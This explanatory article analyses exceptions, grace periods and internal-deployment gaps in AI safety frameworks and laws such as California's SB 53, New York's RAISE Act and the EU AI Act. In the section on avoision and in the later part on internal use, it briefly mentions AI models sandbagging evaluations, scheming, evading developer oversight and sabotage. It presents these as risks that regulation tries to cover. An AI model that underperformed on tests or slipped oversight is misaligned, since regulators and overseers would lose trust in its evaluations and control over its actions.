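# Exemptions and grace periods in AI safety policies and AI law

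## What AI safety commitments require and how exceptions are written into them

AI safety commitments are rules meant to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping their developer's control. Some are policies that companies publish about themselves, and others are laws that the European Union and three US states have passed since 2024. Both contain exceptions, provisions that lift, delay or weaken a duty. An exception can free a university from a reporting duty, give a company another year to prepare, or let it black out part of a safety report. Some exceptions keep a rule workable, but others permit the conduct it is meant to control.

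### The parts of a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes a typical duty on developers of very large AI models, who must publish a transparency report when they release one.

The reporting duty applies to a "frontier developer", which is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must issue a report for each new or substantially modified model before or when it deploys the model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. A "large frontier developer", with annual revenues above $500 million, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that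 a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human supervision, or evading control.

SB 53's exceptions are in its definitions and scattered clauses, not in a separate section. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that uses a new model only among its own staff does not have to publish a report on it. A large developer must still send the state confidential summaries of any risk assessment it makes of such use. Sharing a model with outsiders also doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government,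 and developers may redact trade secrets. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report too, but the civil penalty for failing to publish, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large ones.

### The policies and laws

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most frameworks, the company commits to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and to adding stronger safeguards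 (measures against misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model) if one crosses a set threshold. Nine of the twelve also give conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

Companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median 18%. Most companies qualified their commitments to major steps, including a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and the criteria come from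 much older fields than this one, which is only a few years old.

Some laws now require a framework. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow one, and failing to follow it can bring the same $1 million penalty. A company that writes an exception into this framework therefore narrows its legal duty. Some companies keep their legally required documents separate from their voluntary policies. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the California and EU rules, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Attorneys general may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would violate a framework.

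The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers anyone who places AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). General-purpose AI models can perform a wide range of tasks, and the most capable ones, which carry "systemic risk", are subject to extra duties. The act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties have started in stages. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. The amending law postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products. Duties already in force stayed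 in place, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accompanies the EU AI Act. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign it to show that they meet their legal duties. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that satisfies set criteria. One measure, which METR quotes, requires them to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

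California acted first in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 but approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and the state is now implementing it. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law's logic is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

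New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Legislature's amending text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

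Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that the act is the first state law to require independent safety audits of these developers. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

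### Kinds of exception

The kinds are easiest to tell apart with a simple rule. Suppose a city requires every restaurant kitchen to install a fire-suppression hood.

A scope exclusion uses a definition or threshold to leave something outside the rule from the start, as when the city defines a restaurant as a place with more than twenty seats. An exemption, or carve-out, frees a named class that the rule would otherwise cover, such as school canteens. Neither requires an application, which makes both easy to administer but also allows avoision, conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, a restaurant might remove its twenty-first seat to avoid the rule. A waiver is case-by-case permission not to follow the rule. The owner of a landmark building might ask an inspector to accept a different device, and the inspector can refuse.

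Two kinds of exception depend on time. A grace period delays the deadline for meeting a duty, or its enforcement. For example, a city that requires kitchens to have hoods might give every kitchen until next January to install one. Grandfathering exempts what already existed when the rule took effect, so a kitchen that opened earlier may never need a hood. A grace period ends on its own, but grandfathering can last as long as the old kitchen does, unless the city adds a sunset clause, which ends an exception on a set date if no one renews it.

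An emergency clause, or derogation, permits departure from the rule in urgent or extreme circumstances, such as when a relief kitchen opens after a flood. Finally, a rule can leave discretion to the party it binds. If the city requires a hood "where appropriate" and lets the owner decide what is appropriate, the owner has something close to a waiver without asking for one.

A few words can change a provision from one kind to another. In California, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify themselves, which gives them some discretion. The New York State Legislature adopted nearly the same sentence but required the state office to agree to any other schedule, so its version works like a waiver.

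### Why drafters include exceptions

Cost to small actors is the reason legislators state most openly for exceptions. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

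Laws also make exceptions for research. The New York State Legislature's *Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited New York colleges and universities from the RAISE Act to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Without California's clause on evaluation, a developer that gave an unreleased model to outside testers would have to publish its report by the time testing began, even though the report is supposed to cover the results of risk assessments.

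Some commitments also require things that nobody can yet do. Anthropic's first framework called for evaluations with a sixfold safety buffer, so that the company would notice a dangerous capability well before a model reached it. A year later the company found that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Anthropic (2026) gives this account in its version history, and the 2024 revision replaced the figure with a more general requirement. A company gains from dropping a duty, so its word alone is weak evidence that the duty was unworkable, though Anthropic also disclosed where it had fallen short. A grace period is a milder answer to the same problem. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's delay until January 2027 gives developers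 more time to assess their obligations and comply.

Other exceptions prevent conflicts between laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. California officials may designate an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, and a developer that meets it satisfies the state's reporting rules. Under the engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, meeting a designated federal standard would count as compliance with the whole act, provided that the standard includes equivalent audits.

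Because the future is uncertain, drafters tend to leave room for discretion. Ziosi and her co-authors describe a dilemma in which making rules early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed. Similarly, Anthropic says it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, rather than follow a fixed list of controls, because it cannot yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need. California keeps more of the decision with the state by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine who the law covers.

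Legislators add some exceptions to get a bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that the drafters made "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also took risk assessments of internal use out of public view and added the exemption for lawful federal activity. The analysis is better evidence of motive than a statute's own findings because it records what changed between drafts, but it doesn't show which changes fixed a real defect and which only reduced resistance. Objections can concern real defects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*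 (2026) recounts Hochul's complaint that New York's original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Illinois legislators disagreed with California's on audits, at least, and required them in their own law a year later.

The following table gives one AI provision for each kind of exception.

| Kind of exception | Provision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a "frontier model" | California Legislature, SB 53 |
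| Exemption | Accredited colleges and universities doing academic research on AI models | New York State Legislature, RAISE Act, section 1426 |
| Waiver | A different schedule for reporting internal-use risks, if the state office agrees | New York State Legislature, RAISE Act, section 1422 |
| Grandfathering | Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly | Osborne Clarke, EU AI Act, Article 111 |
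| Grace period | Framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028 | Illinois General Assembly, section 10 |
| Emergency clause | Temporary authorization of a high-risk system before it completes its conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security | Osborne Clarke, EU AI Act, Article 46 |
| Discretion left to the party bound | Grounds for redacting a public risk report "include but are not limited to" four listed ones | Anthropic, section 3.5 |

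## When an exception weakens a rule

An exception does the most damage when companies can rearrange their activities to fit it. The case against exceptions rests on four claims:

1. An exception leaves some of the risk outside the rule.
2. Companies can move activity into the exempt area.
3. Those with the most to gain from moving are often the riskiest.
4. Outsiders cannot see the move.

If all four claims are true, the rule protects people less than its text suggests. Evidence from older industries supports some of the claims better than others.

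### An illustrative example

As a made-up example, suppose a technology carries 100 units of risk, and a new rule halves the risk it covers. If 20 units are exempt, the rule cuts the other 80 to 40, and the total falls from 100 to 60. In general, if a rule cuts covered risk by a share r, and a share e of the risk is exempt, total risk falls by r(1 − e), which here is 50% × (1 − 20%) = 40%.

Suppose that companies move activity, without breaking the rule, until half of the risk is exempt. The unchanged rule cuts the remaining 50 units to 25. With the 50 exempt units, the total is 75, so the overall cut has shrunk to 25%.

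This calculation assumes that an activity is equally risky wherever it takes place, but a company that moves might drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. If the 30 units that moved doubled in risk, the total would be 25 + 20 + 60, or 105 units, which is worse than having no rule.

### Testing the four claims

How much risk an exception leaves out depends on who is exempt. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie 2009) simulated a carbon market for California's electricity sector. When the program exempted out-of-state producers, it achieved about a third of the emissions cuts of a complete program, at more than twice the cost per ton. In the formula, that is like exempting two-thirds of the risk. But Fowlie also showed that if the exempt firms are cleaner than the regulated ones, exempting them can lead to lower total emissions than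 regulating everyone, because production shifts toward them. An exemption for actors who really are low-risk may therefore do little harm or even help.

The US mortgage market provides evidence that activity does move. Shadow banks are lenders that don't take deposits and so avoid much of the regulation that applies to ordinary banks. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) found that these lenders nearly doubled their market share between 2007 and 2015, and were more likely to gain share where banks faced tighter constraints. It used a quantitative model to attribute roughly 60% of the growth to regulation and 30% to technology. However, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that shadow banks replaced ordinary banks in making loans that are easy to sell on, but not loans that they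 would have to finance themselves. The ease of moving probably varies for AI too, since a company can quickly change how it describes a product but would lose a lot of money by giving up its European customers.

The mortgage evidence also partly supports the claim that the riskiest activity moves. Shadow banks gained more market share among less creditworthy borrowers and made three-quarters of the loans to the most indebted ones. But some customers seem to have moved for better service. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others and appeared to offer a higher-quality product.

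Whether outsiders can see a move depends on what records they have. Economists could follow the mortgage shift because they had detailed data on loans. Outsiders have less data on AI. In California, for example, the state receives summaries of the risks of internal use, but the public doesn't.

### Avoision in AI law

Companies could use avoision to move activity without breaking the law. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the EU AI Act for opportunities to do this, much as a security tester searches software for weaknesses. They cite estimates that complying could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs, which gives companies a reason to escape the act's duties. Because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, companies also have a reason to do so legally.

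Yew and colleagues included a strategy only if it complied with the letter of the act, went against the act's intent in some way, and made economic sense for the company, for instance by costing less than compliance. They sorted the strategies into three tiers, according to whether a company targets the act's scope, its exemptions or its categories.

A company can try to stay outside a law's scope altogether. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. The AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, so a company might have an employee make the final decision, then argue that the system only gives advice. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the harm could remain. A company might also keep both the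 system and the employee outside the EU and send in only the employee's decision. One of the act's recitals, which are explanatory statements before the articles, partly addresses this by extending the act to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU.

Exemptions attract companies that the law would otherwise cover. The act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, but doesn't clearly exclude commercial research from this exemption. A company could label early product work as research, knowing that some of the data or models may later be used in products. Japan similarly used a research exemption to continue hunting whales. Companies could also exploit the act's open-source exemptions through "open-washing", presenting a model as open while withholding much of what others need to use it.

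Companies can also accept that a law applies to them but aim for a category with lighter requirements. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck, which faced less burdensome environmental requirements than a passenger car. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations should count as carrying systemic risk. A developer might use a model above that line to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well but stays below it. The developer might also report only the tests on which its model looks weak, or train the model to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Yew and colleagues compare sandbagging to the devices that Volkswagen installed to reduce its cars' emissions during testing. That comparison suggests sandbagging is plain evasion, since it's hard to see how deceiving a regulator could comply with even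 the letter of the act.

Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that little had been documented so far about companies avoiding the AI Act in these ways, and they often relied on precedents from other fields. No court had yet interpreted the act, and judges may reject some of the strategies. When Illinois residents sued Google over biometric data, the company argued that the state's law did not cover conduct on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for finding a law's weak points than for measuring how much protection it has lost.

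Avoision can also be hard to tell from a response that legislators would welcome. A developer that makes a model less dangerous to qualify for lighter duties is doing what a risk-based law encourages. Yew and colleagues note that loopholes sometimes lead to socially useful innovation.

### Why a rule may need an exit

The formula r(1 − e) treats the strictness of the rule as fixed, but a strict rule may be adopted only if it has exceptions. A rule that halves the risk it covers and exempts half of the total risk still cuts total risk by 25%. That is better than a rule with no exceptions that cuts risk by 20%, and much better than a strict rule that nobody adopts.

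Political scientists have developed this argument for treaties, which governments can refuse to sign or later abandon. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that agree to keep trade barriers low. In each period, each government faces unpredictable pressure from its own industries to raise barriers. An escape clause lets the government raise them temporarily if it pays a penalty whose size the countries negotiated in advance.

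If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they never use the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. The best penalty is low enough that a government under great pressure would rather accept it than leave, but high enough to discourage routine use. The clause also makes an agreement easier to reach, because neither side has to accept terms that it can never adjust.

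Trade history supports the claim that governments turn to other forms of relief when an official exception is hard to use. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), had an escape clause that required governments to compensate affected exporters or face retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, which are extra charges on imports sold below fair value and required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onward. They also pressed exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Negotiators eventually banned those voluntary limits and made the escape clause easier to use by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use. The same substitution could happen in AI policy, where a demanding waiver process achieves little if a company can get the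 same relief by reinterpreting a definition.

A rule can require those who use an exception to justify it rather than pay for it. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that compensation and retaliation came to play only a trivial role in the trade system. Governments instead had to prove that specific circumstances justified departing from the rules, and other governments could challenge that proof, as they did after the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002.

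Evidence also suggests that exits encourage commitment. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) found that countries with their own antidumping laws were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The analysis corrected for the possibility that membership itself leads countries to adopt such laws. *Over-commitment and backsliding in international trade* (Kucik and Pelc) found that beyond a certain point, deeper commitments made countries more likely to backslide. Still, Rosendorff and Milner point out that major arms control treaties contained no temporary exit, although some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms than over trade.

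The treaty argument applies most directly to voluntary AI policies, because a company can abandon its own rule, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A company cannot repeal a law, so for laws the argument mainly concerns whether legislators will pass them. California's experience partly fits the argument, because SB 53, the successor to a vetoed bill, became law with concessions it needed to win over opponents.

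### What governments did with an exit

Human rights treaties are a harder case because they allow exceptions during emergencies, when governments are most tempted to violate rights. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may temporarily suspend (or "derogate from") some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. The bans on torture and slavery, among others, stay in force. The government must also tell the United Nations which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension will end.

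*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) compiled derogations from this treaty and its European and American counterparts. Its statistical analysis covered 1,193 cases, each a year in which a member country experienced an emergency. Governments derogated in only about 20% of them. Stable democracies, and countries whose courts could review government decisions, were the most likely to derogate. Among governments that derogated, stable democracies also gave more information about which rights they had suspended and for how long.

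Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute this to domestic politics. A government that answers to voters and judges can use a formal notice to argue that its measures are necessary, temporary and lawful, which gives it time to deal with the crisis. Governments that don't answer to voters or judges have little need for permission, and when they did derogate, they generally disclosed little and kept derogating for several years in a row. Democracies with strong courts sometimes derogated for long periods too, but mainly when they faced extreme violence.

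These findings complicate the claim that the riskiest actors are quick to use exceptions. Many of the worst offenders violated the treaty without using its official exception. When breaking a rule has no consequences, enforcement matters more than whether the rule has an exception.

The study shows which governments derogated, but not whether derogating protected anyone. Helfer reports another study by the political scientist Eric Neumayer, who found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, including some that no government may suspend. Neumayer found no such increase in democracies that derogated. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 100 countries declared emergencies, but fewer than 30 formally derogated. *Pandemic Pass?* (2024) compared 139 countries over 15 months and found that the countries that derogated were more likely to set time limits and less likely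 to discriminate or to violate protected rights. Formal notice may have led to useful scrutiny, but governments that already intended to behave well may also have been more willing to give it.

### Five questions for judging an exception

The safeguards in Article 4, together with the evidence on how governments used them, suggest five questions to ask of any exception.

An exception is easy to use if the party that benefits can grant it to itself without review. Governments declare their own emergencies, but courts can overrule them. Britain's highest court and the European Court of Human Rights both rejected Britain's derogation after the September 2001 attacks because it applied only to foreigners. A company that alone decides when a safety measure is "appropriate" faces no comparable check.

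Trade rules on exceptions came to rely on proof of specific circumstances that other countries could dispute. An AI developer might likewise have to show that a test is unworkable, or that a model it wants to exempt poses little risk. An exception depends more on trust when the claim supporting it is hard to check.

How much scrutiny an exception gets depends partly on who is told about it. Hafner-Burton and colleagues imagine a government that suspends two freedoms in one region for twelve months. Once it has announced those limits, voters and judges can tell when it exceeds them. A confidential notice to a regulator allows less scrutiny than a public one, although it may protect information that would be dangerous to publish. Neither kind of notice does much good if the people who receive it have no power to act.

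**What duties remain?** An exception can lift one duty and leave others in place. For example, California requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report but not a full risk summary. If the remaining duties cut exempt risk by a share s, the total cut becomes r(1 − e) + se. In the invented example, where half the risk is exempt, remaining duties that cut exempt risk by 20% would raise the total cut from 25% to 35%.

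An end date forces a government to decide again whether to keep an exception, but that decision can become routine. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that countries that had derogated recently were more likely to do so again. Peru's constitution limited each state of emergency to 60 days unless the government declared another, and from 1983 to 1992 the country filed an average of 16.5 derogations a year.

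## Exemptions for AI used inside the company that built it

Most duties in AI law begin when a company releases a model. But a company can use a model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, to write software, run experiments or analyze customer data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules treat such use. The paper cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI's goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

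### From experiment to daily work

Internal deployment means using a model for real work only inside the company that developed it. External deployment means giving customers or the public access. Internal deployment also differs from development, when the company is still building the model, and from testing, when the company runs the model to learn what it can do.

Testing and deployment can overlap. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, and for a few weeks researchers only test it. In February some of them let it fix bugs in their code, partly to see how well it does. By April half the research staff uses it every day, and in June it designs and launches training experiments overnight. The company has clearly deployed the model by June, but nobody decided to deploy it, and the work it did in February was also a test. If a rule applies from deployment onward, the company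 could plausibly give several dates for when it took effect.

The date matters because internal models are often less restricted than released ones. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research and development. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An employee could misuse that access, or the model could behave in unintended ways. Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects later products, since a company that uses its best model to design the next one makes choices that outsiders cannot examine.

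There are good reasons to treat internal use more lightly than a public release. The users are known employees and the company controls the computers, so it may not need every safeguard it would use against anonymous customers. Some safety research also requires models without their usual restrictions, and writing a full report on every experiment would slow both that research and other internal work. These reasons are strong for the tests in January but much weaker for the overnight experiments in June, when the model has more access and fewer people are watching.

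### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat internal use in nearly the same way. Both require a public report only when a model is released to a third party, so the company in the example would never have to publish one. Its other duties depend on its size. If it is a large frontier developer, its published framework must describe how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also review its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and submit the confidential quarterly summaries. Reports of safety incidents must state whether internal use was involved.

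Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many employees use a model, how long they use it, how closely they connect it to other systems or how much they rely on its output. The company in the example might choose April, or it might choose June because staff had checked the model's work until then. The quarterly summaries limit the harm from a late date because they don't depend on the word. But they cover only assessments the company has made, so a company that assesses a model late will have little to report early on.

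New York, unlike California, will have a register of large developers. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and it must renew the statement every two years. The register will list companies, but not the models that each company uses internally. The New York law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a model that only a company's California staff built and use.

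Unlike the RAISE Act, California's law protects whistleblowers. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are the most likely to know about a problem but are only a small part of the workforce. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns and update them monthly on its investigation.

### The European dispute over models that are never sold

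The EU AI Act, by contrast, distinguishes a model from a system. A model is the trained software, and a system is what people use, such as a model connected to a chat window or to a company's code. Duties for systems begin when a company places one on the market or puts it into service, and Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the company's own use. A company that starts using its own AI system in the EU therefore appears to be covered.

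However, the duties that matter most for frontier developers apply to general-purpose models, and the article on the act's scope mentions those models only when discussing their placement on the market. Recital 97 partly fills this gap by treating a company's own model as if it were on the market once the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Using a model for daily work usually means connecting it to tools and data, which makes it part of a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company would be covered.

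Under the same recital, though, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarizes staff meetings would probably be exempt. A model that writes the training code for the company's next commercial product seems essential to that product, but the company could argue that its engineers would have written the code anyway. Recitals help interpret a law but do not create duties, so a court could also give this one limited weight.

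In September 2026, after the Digital Omnibus had amended the EU AI Act, it was still unsettled whether the act covers models used only inside the company that built them. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies cannot assume a model is exempt because it stays in-house. Kwon and Casper also doubt that the act's exemption for scientific research would help a company whose research serves its own products.

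Even if the act covers an internal model, regulators may learn little about it. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must give the EU a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when it places the model on the market. For purely internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly reports of serious incidents and the company's framework, which describes its general processes. This seems to conflict with their reading of Recital 97. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the developer should arguably have to submit the detailed report as well.

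### A federal bill that stops at the company's door

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill senators introduced in September 2025, has the clearest exception for internal use. It defines "deploy" as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A separate clause requires developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation program and to hand over code, training data and trained parameters on request. That clause could apply to the company in the example if its research counts as use in interstate or foreign commerce. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a noncompliant model, and this company never planned to release its model or give access to it outside its own custody.

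Officials would also have to know about the model before they could request anything. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because officials need information to establish that a company is covered but can demand it only from covered companies. A developer could use a powerful model internally for years without taking part in the program, and officials might find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released something.

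This is an odd result for a bill that directs officials to test for "scheming behavior" and loss of control. Models have more access and fewer restrictions inside a company, so those dangers are at least as likely to appear there as among its customers.

### Models that keep changing and regulators who can't see them

Kwon and Casper group these problems into three gaps: the laws' scope is unclear, the laws assess models at fixed points although internal models keep changing, and regulators know too little about what companies use internally.

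Customers want a product that behaves the same way from week to week, which gives a company reason to release distinct versions. Staff have less need for consistency. They can retrain an internal model on the company's own code every day, give it new tools or make several variants for different teams. In the example, an assessment from January might barely apply to the model that runs experiments in June, even if no single change seemed important. The state laws address this with quarterly summaries, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, though companies largely decide for themselves which changes count. Quarterly reporting has an advantage over a report tied to release because it continues even if the company never announces a new version.

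A released model also produces evidence that its developer does not control, because users complain, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors examine it. An internal model produces almost none of this evidence. Incident reports to officials cover failures but not the ordinary use that led up to them, and the state laws require summaries of assessments, not the underlying data. Neither state can independently check whether a summary is accurate. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit their plans and results before they can sell the drug.

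The following table simplifies Kwon and Casper's comparison.

| Rules | Does internal use trigger duties? | When must the company reassess or report again? | What do officials learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes for systems put into service for own use; disputed for some models | When capabilities change materially, in the developer's judgment | General framework and serious incidents; detailed report when a model is placed on the market |
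| California, SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" is undefined | Summaries every quarter; framework review every year | Confidential summaries; incidents within 15 days; no register |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, but "extensively" is undefined | Summaries every quarter; framework review every year | Confidential summaries; incidents within 72 hours; register of developers |
| Federal bill | On paper, but the ban applies only to release outside the company | No set point for a model; officials update their plan for Congress every year | Code, data and parameters on request, if officials know whom to ask |

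The comparison dates from January 2026 and covers the text of the rules. New York's law was not yet in force and California's was months old, so nobody could measure how much the summaries reveal in practice.

### What companies require of themselves

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models but only some internal ones. It includes an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. High-stakes misalignment here means that a model with extensive access might carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At a minimum, the report must include any internal model that the company uses for large-scale,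 fully autonomous research.

That minimum is a firmer boundary than "extensively", and the model in the example might cross it in June. But Anthropic doesn't have to publish before staff start using the model. If it finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has publicly analyzed, it has 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must also explain how the company decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Staff may therefore have been using the model for some time before the public learns about the risk, and the delay grows if the finding comes late.

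Anthropic's test for internal models also covers only misalignment and automated research. An internal model that could help an employee build a biological weapon, but posed neither of those risks, would not meet the test. The policy addresses dangerous insiders elsewhere. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that developers adopt an internal usage policy and controls that bind even the chief executive. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for that stage includes keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior.

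OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers internal models if they are significant agents (systems that can act on their own) and represent a substantial increase in capability. The requirements depend on the danger, which the framework rates in three areas using two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. If a model is rated High in biology, OpenAI must protect it from theft, but needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. A High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls, although a model that speeds up AI research may do most of that work inside the company.

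The Critical threshold applies earlier, during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached it until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, whether or not it planned to release the model. The framework therefore has no exception for internal use, or even training, of the most dangerous models.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with the law, is less clear. It covers models that outsiders can use, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. SB 53 lists that risk as only one example of the internal risks that a framework must address. The document doesn't obviously cover others, such as an employee using an internal model to plan an attack. OpenAI's voluntary framework may deal with that case in practice, but a regulator would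 find it harder to enforce.

Outside testing raises a similar problem of timing. A company can truthfully say that independent experts tested a model before release even if thousands of employees had already been using it for months. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, asks them about this timing in a questionnaire. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), companies had to state whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad internal deployment", or whether only the tests for scheming, cyberattacks and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) came first. Companies were also asked how much safety testing they required before such deployment, and one possible answer was that they had no formal requirements.

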